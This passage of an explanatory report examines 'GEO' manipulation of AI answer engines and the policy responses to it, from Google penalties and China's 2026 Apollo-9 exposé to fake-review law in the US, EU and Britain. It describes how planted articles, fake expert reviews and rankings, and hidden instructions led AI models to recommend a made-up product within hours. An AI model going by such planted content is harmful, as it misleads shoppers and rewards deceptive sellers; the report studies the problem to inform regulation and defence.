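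Google's penalties now seem to reach established firms. In *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* (Schwartz, 2026), the consultant Marie Haynes describes going from almost no requests for help with manual actions to several a week, mostly from "legitimate long standing businesses". These are only one consultant's clients, and a legitimate business may well have published hundreds of worthless AI pages. Another consultant says some sites lose over 90% of their traffic overnight.

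Such heavy penalties can deter manipulation even when Google rarely catches anyone. In the earlier game, North gains 4 a week by manipulating, whatever South does. If a penalty took away 90% of North's honest weekly return of 10 for half a year, North would lose 234, so a weekly penalty risk of about 1.7% would cancel the gain. But if honest shops also face a 1% weekly risk of a mistaken penalty, the risk for manipulators has to be about 2.7%, because only the extra risk from manipulating deters a shop. Wrongful penalties therefore weaken deterrence as well as hurting honest shops.

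A content farm can escape a penalty by switching domains, but a shop with an established name can't do so as easily, and recovery is slow. Google says its automated systems may take months to detect that a site now complies with its rules. An engine can avoid some of this harm by rewarding verifiable content and using records of what sites have delivered, because it can then give one page more credit without declaring another to be spam. Martinez recommends judging any defence by its false positives and its effects on competition and the variety of sources, as well as by how many attacks it stops.

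## What law and public policy can do

An answer engine can demote a page, but it can't fine the agency that wrote it or the shop that paid for it. Regulators can, and regulators in China have begun fining agencies.

### The Chinese exposé

On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights show broadcast an investigation into companies that sell places in AI answers. 环球网's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告* carries the broadcaster's own account. One company said it had served more than 200 clients in a year and promised a top-three place on any AI platform. To test the method, an industry insider bought a program called Liqing GEO from an online shop and used it to advertise the Apollo-9, a made-up wristband with supposed "quantum entanglement" sensors. Two hours after the first articles went online, an AI model repeated the claims when asked about the Apollo-9.

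This was another hoax on a topic nobody else had written about, the Apollo-9 wristband. In a more demanding next step, the insider published eight fake expert reviews, two fake industry rankings and one fake user review over three days. Two AI models then placed the wristband high on their lists of recommendations in response to a request for smart health wristbands that didn't name a product.

Li, who runs the company behind the program, described the publishers' dilemma from a seller's perspective, saying that businesses want everyone else to stop "poisoning" AI models while they do it themselves or do it to a rival. Li profits from making the practice sound universal, but the low prices make wide use plausible. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古, 2026) reports packages priced from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) to several thousand yuan. Some buyers were also harmed. A logistics firm founded in 2024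 found that its provider's articles celebrated the firm's tenth anniversary. A moving company paid several thousand yuan and had gained no visibility nearly a month later.

### What regulators did next

Cheng (2026) reports in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that ByteDance said such systems did not affect its chatbot Doubao, and that Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's reply does not address the problem, because a model can reason well from false pages and still give false answers.

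In April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a campaign against AI abuses, including data poisoning, and opened a channel for public reports. By July it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Those totals also cover unregistered models and missing AI labels, so they don't show how much poisoning the campaign stopped. The second phase turned to other problems, and 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists seven kinds of case, none of which is data poisoning.

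Local market regulators have fined at least two GEO providers. *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (杨, 2026) reports that Beijing Baifu invented an AI search result giving itself a score of 99.6 and 49% of the market, then spread these figures through media intermediaries to improve its own place in AI answers. The regulator fined Baifu 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for these claims about itself, not for the campaigns it ran for its 27 clients. *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (IT之家, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen provider received the same fine in October for inventing industry ratings and posting them on several social platforms. Neither account mentions a penalty for a client.

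These fines are probably too small to deter a successful provider. National Business Daily's *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？* (2026) puts the price of a place in an answer at about 2,000 yuan. A provider that charged 200 clients that price would take in 400,000 yuan, eight times the fine.

The trade survived the exposé. In June, 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reported that the publicity had made more people aware of it, and that providers now sold "source management" and more accurate "brand perception" instead of offering to "influence the model's answer". In late September, Yicai's *起底GEO黑灰产业链* (2026) still described the deceptive form of the trade as rampant.

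### False claims and technical interference

China had no regulation specific to GEO when the exposé aired, but the Shenzhen regulator was able to use the general ban on false publicity in the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and a similar provision for online competition.

Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that this route is easier. In their account, a regulator who can show that a ranking is invented doesn't also have to prove that an AI model cited it or that it fooled a customer. The law can therefore punish a failed attempt, as Hu recommends. The regulator would need evidence of both the technique and its effect to show that a firm interfered with the engine itself, and one bad answer wouldn't be enough.

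Random variation makes that evidence hard to collect. Suppose an engine recommends a projector in two of ten answers before a campaign and in six of ten afterwards. If the campaign had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 17% of the time. Collecting a hundred answers before and a hundred after would show whether the rate had changed, but would not identify who had changed it. Chen and Zhu therefore want clients and providers to keep records of what they published, where and when.

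The main liability would fall on a client that ordered the falsehoods or knowingly tolerated them. A provider that invented them or knowingly helped would be separately liable. An AI company would be neither automatically liable for citing a false page nor automatically exempt. The hardest case is a campaign that selects and repeats individually true statements until the engine gives a one-sided answer.

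### Existing law in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule against fake reviews since October 2024. Businesses may not write, buy or sell consumer reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. A business that knowingly breaks the rule can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. Hosting other people's reviews does not by itself break the rule.

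The rule defines a consumer review partly by where it appears, on a site that collects and displays reviews, so a fake review posted there still counts if its purpose is to influence a model. A testimonial has to be a message that consumers are likely to take for a customer's opinion, and text hidden from every human visitor would probably not qualify. Fake experts of the kind used for the Apollo-9 also fall outside this part of the rule. The FTC can pursue them under its general power over deceptive practices, but it usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first offence under that power alone.

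Another part of the rule, which suits AI answers rather well, prohibits a business from passing off a review site it controls as independent. The ban covers a projector maker that sets up a fake testing laboratory to rank itself first, but not one that openly ranks itself first on its own website.

The FTC would have to use its general powers against a hidden instruction that contains no false statement. The agency could call the instruction unfair if the instruction caused substantial injury that shoppers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by any benefit. Shoppers can't avoid an instruction they can't see, but the FTC would still have to show that it led them to make a worse purchase.

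The FTC has also wavered over the makers of writing tools. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI service could produce detailed reviews unrelated to anything the user had experienced, and barred it from selling such a service. In December 2025 it set that order aside, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. A program like Liqing GEO would be an easier target because it also published the articles.

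### Existing law in the European Union and Britain

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews, regardless of who or what reads them. Its general rules cover other misleading conduct by a trader or anyone acting for it, including a GEO agency, if that conduct is likely to affect what the average consumer buys.

The closest precedent for text written for a machine is a 2013 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Visys, a maker of sorting machines, had put names associated with its competitor BEST into its website's metatags, labels that search engines read and visitors don't see. The court held that this was advertising under the directive on misleading and comparative advertising, even though the immediate reader was a search engine. A hidden instruction to a language model looks very similar. To win, a claimant would still have to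 show that the text misleads people or breaks the rules on comparisons.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also bans fake reviews and the sale of services that help traders obtain them. The Competition and Markets Authority can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. In 2025, Google and Amazon promised the authority they would take stronger action against fake reviews, but they made those promises under the earlier law.

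| Jurisdiction | Fake customer review | Hidden instruction with no false claim | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Unlawful as false publicity | Needs proof of technical interference | Client and GEO provider |
| United States | Violates the FTC's review rule | Possibly an unfair practice | Businesses that write, buy or sell the review |
| European Union | Always unfair | Can be advertising, but must also mislead | Trader and anyone acting for it |
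| Britain | Always unfair | Possibly a misleading practice | Trader and sellers of fake-review services |

The well-known fake-review cases in all three Western jurisdictions concern text that shoppers read, and no court there seems to have ruled on text written for a language model. Consumer law also applies only to commercial conduct. The BBC journalist's hot-dog page and the Reddit story about Trump and rabies advertised nothing, so it would not cover them, as most defenders of free speech would want.

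National borders hinder enforcement less against clients than against the vendors they hire. If a British shop hires a Chinese vendor for $14, the British authority may never reach the vendor, but it can fine the shop. An anonymous content farm with no product to sell leaves the authority no such business to fine.

### Disclosing paid influence

Disclosure rules are meant to reduce the reward for manipulation. In the earlier game, a shop pays 2 to gain 6 in business. If a disclosure label led shoppers to discount the recommendation by more than two-thirds, the gain would fall below 2 and the shop would lose money on the campaign.

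EU law already requires anyone who provides search results to disclose payments for higher ranking. In 2013 the FTC likewise warned search companies that failing to distinguish advertising from ordinary results could be deceptive. Both address payments to the search company, but a GEO client pays an agency, and the search company may not know about it. In Global Times' *《环球时报》记者调查采访GEO服务公司* (2026), the law professor Yao Jia describes an AI summary that could list four famous cleansing oils and one obscure brand with extravagant user praise. Such a summary looks like an advertisement but often isn't labeled as one.

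EU and British law also ban paid editorial content that doesn't disclose the payment. But even when an honest publisher labels an article as sponsored, the engine may drop the label when it summarises the text. Lawmakers could require engines to include such labels in their answers. This fairly modest change wouldn't stop sellers who already break the law by omitting the label, and their articles might look more trustworthy beside labelled ones.

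The duty would also need a narrow definition. A small shop that pays someone to tidy its own product page shouldn't need a warning label, because readers already know the page is the shop's own marketing. In the United States, a broad duty on engines would face a First Amendment challenge as compelled speech, but courts more readily accept short factual disclosures in advertising.

### Audit access and shared reports

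Researchers with access to an engine's records could see which pages it retrieved, which it removed and how its answers changed. Such access would make manipulation riskier for publishers if it led to more penalties, and less likely to succeed if engineers used the findings.

The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection. The rule covers services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated, including Google Search and Bing since 2023. The threshold spares smaller companies the expense of providing data, but their engines get less scrutiny. Manipulators could also learn what works from detailed findings, so researchers might have to delay publishing them.

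Shared reporting would make a trick discovered on one engine less likely to work on others. It could also help remove false claims that remain in copies and cached pages after their author deletes the original. Chen and Zhu suggest repeated tests over time to check whether a correction has worked.

A useful report would need to include the question, the answer, the cited pages and the date. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents is a weaker template. Its AI-generated summary in *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026) attributes the Chinese cases to poisoned training data. Live retrieval is a much better explanation, because the Apollo-9 appeared in an answer within two hours and the model listed the new article as its source.

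Some of Li's customers want to damage competitors, and they could also do so by submitting false reports to a shared list. If several engines acted on the report automatically, a small shop could disappear from all of them at once, so the shop would need notice and a quick appeal.

### Lists of trusted sources

Some Chinese journalists and scholars want the government to create a whitelist of sources for AI models to prioritize. This would make planted articles less likely to succeed and more expensive to place. According to a China Advertising Association official quoted by Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), DeepSeek already puts government sites, registered brand sites and central media in its top tier and classes accounts without news credentials as high risk.

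But one GEO provider told the same newspaper that it pays for space on news websites because models give established media more weight. A white list would make that space more valuable, and some listed outlets would probably sell it. The list would also put independent reviewers at a disadvantage, however careful their tests were.

Government lists also raise the most serious free-speech objection. 数据猿's *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* reports a warning from China's Ministry of State Security that hostile foreign forces use GEO to spread rumours. If officials treat unwelcome political claims the same way as invented product reviews, they could use a measure meant to protect shoppers to censor political speech.

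### Paying for cited work

Paying publishers could restore some of the reward for original work that answer engines take away, as in Wu and colleagues' model. Copyright only gives publishers limited help in demanding payment. It protects a reviewer's wording but not the fact that a projector makes 28 decibels of noise, and the EU's special right for press publishers doesn't cover links or very short extracts.

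A payment for each citation would also reward manipulation. In the earlier game, manipulating alone raises North's return by 4. If the engine also paid each shop a quarter of the business the shop got from answers, that gain would rise to 5.5.

Payments under Canada's Online News Act don't depend on citations, so an outlet can't increase its share by planting text for a model. Under a 2023 arrangement that predates widespread AI answers, Google pays news organisations 100 million Canadian dollars a year, adjusted for inflation, and each outlet's share depends largely on how many journalists it employs. But the share doesn't depend on the quality of their work, and a reviewer who works alone gets nothing, however careful their testing, because an eligible outlet generally needs at least two journalists. Meta responded to the law by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. An answer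 engine could likewise stop using the publishers it would have to pay and rely more on pages it can use for free, including those written to manipulate it.
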